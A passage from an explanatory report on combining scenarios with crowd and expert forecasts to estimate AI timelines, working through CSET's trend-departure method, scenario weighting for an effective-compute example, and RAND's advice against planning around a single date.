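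Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020), in *Future Indices*, then linked the scenarios to a crowd of about 1,000 registered forecasters, most of them graduate students. They broke each scenario into predictors, such as rising tensions, and found measurable quantities for each predictor, such as trade. Then they asked the crowd to forecast these quantities and compared the answers with what past data alone would suggest. They called the gap "trend departure":

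$$\text{trend departure} = \frac{\text{crowd forecast} - \text{projection from past data}}{\text{width of the projection's 95\% interval}}$$

The crowd expected trade between the two countries to be $505 billion in 2021, $142 billion below the projection. Dividing that gap by the interval's width of $156 billion gave a departure of 0.9 toward less trade. Averaging this with figures for visas, public opinion and military flights gave 0.6 for rising tensions.

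Page and colleagues concluded that the two scenarios with rising tensions were the most likely, but they chose not to add up the predictors into a score for each scenario because they feared this would magnify errors in the choice of measures. Their published figures show that this concern was justified. In this table, a positive number means that the crowd's forecast points toward the scenario.

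| Predictor | Domestic & Securitized | Virtually Integrated | Tense Economic-Security Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China tensions | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| Defence spending on AI research | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Commercial spending on AI research | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Migration of skilled workers | 0.3 | −0.3 | Not used |
| Remote work in technology | −5.2 | 5.2 | Not used |
| Simple average | −0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
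| Average without remote work | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.3 |

With a simple average, Virtually Integrated would have ranked first by a wide margin, because remote work had jumped during the pandemic. Without the remote-work measure, it ranks last. The world of 2025, with a booming AI industry and high tensions, looked most like Tense Economic-Security Balance on both of the original axes. The method gave a roughly correct result only because people used their judgement about the numbers.

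CSET later tried putting crowd forecasts into a debate among experts and policymakers, since forecasts had not found a regular place in policymaking.

Other hybrids start from different scenarios. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024) describes a project with Metaculus in which the institute imagined worst cases involving AI and nuclear weapons, identified the trends that would have to combine to produce them, and had professional forecasters estimate the chance of each trend. This is a sensible way to study a disaster, but it doesn't estimate the chance of the disaster itself. If three trends each have a 30% chance, the chance that all three occur is 2.7% if they are independent and 30% if they always occur together. The method also assigns no probabilities to the less dramatic futures that a timeline needs.

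The Forecasting Research Institute directly asks its experts for the probabilities of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. Their answers provide scenario weights immediately, and the institute can ask again to see how the weights change. But its scenarios describe what AI will be able to do, which is what a timeline is meant to predict, so the probabilities are better used to check a finished forecast than to produce one.

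### Supplying the weights in the running example

The slow, trend and fast scenarios in the running example are bands of growth in effective compute, so forecasters in a tournament can estimate their weights directly. The question would be how much effective compute grew during 2027, with three possible answers: less than 12x, 12x to 32x, or more than 32x. To pass the clairvoyance test, the question must also specify the source for training compute, the method for estimating efficiency and the date when somebody will calculate the answer.

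Suppose the crowd gives the slow, trend and fast bands weights of 30%, 50% and 20%. Replacing the earlier weights of 25%, 55% and 20% with these lowers the chance of month-long tasks by the end of 2028 from 70% to 68%. The new weights come from people whose track records anyone can check, and the group can score the weights in 2028.

One could instead work out the weights from forecasts of easier questions. Suppose the largest known training run has a 20%, 60% or 90% chance of growing at least threefold in 2027 under the slow, trend and fast scenarios. Suppose also that the chance of a reported 50-hour horizon is 30%, 50% or 70% under the same scenarios, the more realistic of the values used earlier. If the crowd forecasts both events, the two forecasts and the rule that the weights add up to one give three equations, which determine the three weights.

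| Crowd's chance of threefold growth | Crowd's chance of a 50-hour report | Slow, trend, fast | Month-long tasks by end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 50% | 0.40, 0.20, 0.40 | 67% |
| 58% | 50% | 0.20, 0.60, 0.20 | 72% |
| 60% | 50% | 0.00, 1.00, 0.00 | 78% |

Changing one forecast by two percentage points shifts the trend scenario's weight by 40 points. Crowd forecasts are not that precise, so deriving weights this way is unreliable.

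Easier questions are still good for adjusting weights that the group already has. If $q$ is the crowd's probability for an event $E$, the adjusted weight of scenario $s$ is

$$w_s' = q\,P(s \mid E) + (1-q)\,P(s \mid \text{not } E)$$

This averages the weights the group would hold if $E$ happened and if it didn't. The group's own weights imply a 49% chance of the 50-hour report. If the crowd says 60%, the weights move to 0.23, 0.55 and 0.22, and the chance for the end of 2028 rises from 70% to 71%. The effect should be this small because the event hasn't happened yet and the crowd has probably looked at the same METR chart.

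### RAND's case against optimising for a date

Sarma and colleagues want planners to use forecasts to decide which scenarios to prepare for, rather than use scenarios to estimate a date. They think policymakers should focus on how to prepare for a range of futures, and they warn against building plans around a single estimate or the future that feels most comfortable.

They recommend plans that can serve different aims, adapt to surprises and withstand shocks. They would also base different policies on different evidence. Safety measures should respond to what AI systems can do, labour policy can wait for measurable effects on jobs, and investment in innovation should continue regardless of beliefs about timelines. This is good advice, and it lets a government act while experts disagree.

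The running example shows why the warning against single estimates is right. Its median date is May 2028, so a ministry that plans to be ready by then has an even chance of being late. To keep that chance to 10%, it has to be ready by August 2027. The ministry can work out the earlier date only from a full set of probabilities, so the warning also supports keeping the weights.

Sarma and colleagues report that in war games held in 2024, the policies participants recommended varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. If the advice depends that strongly on the time available, planners can't ignore the question of when AGI will arrive.

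Their own analysis also lacks a developed scenario of long stagnation. They largely assume that investment and progress will continue, though at varying rates. A planner who follows their advice to prepare for a range of futures will have to write that scenario herself.
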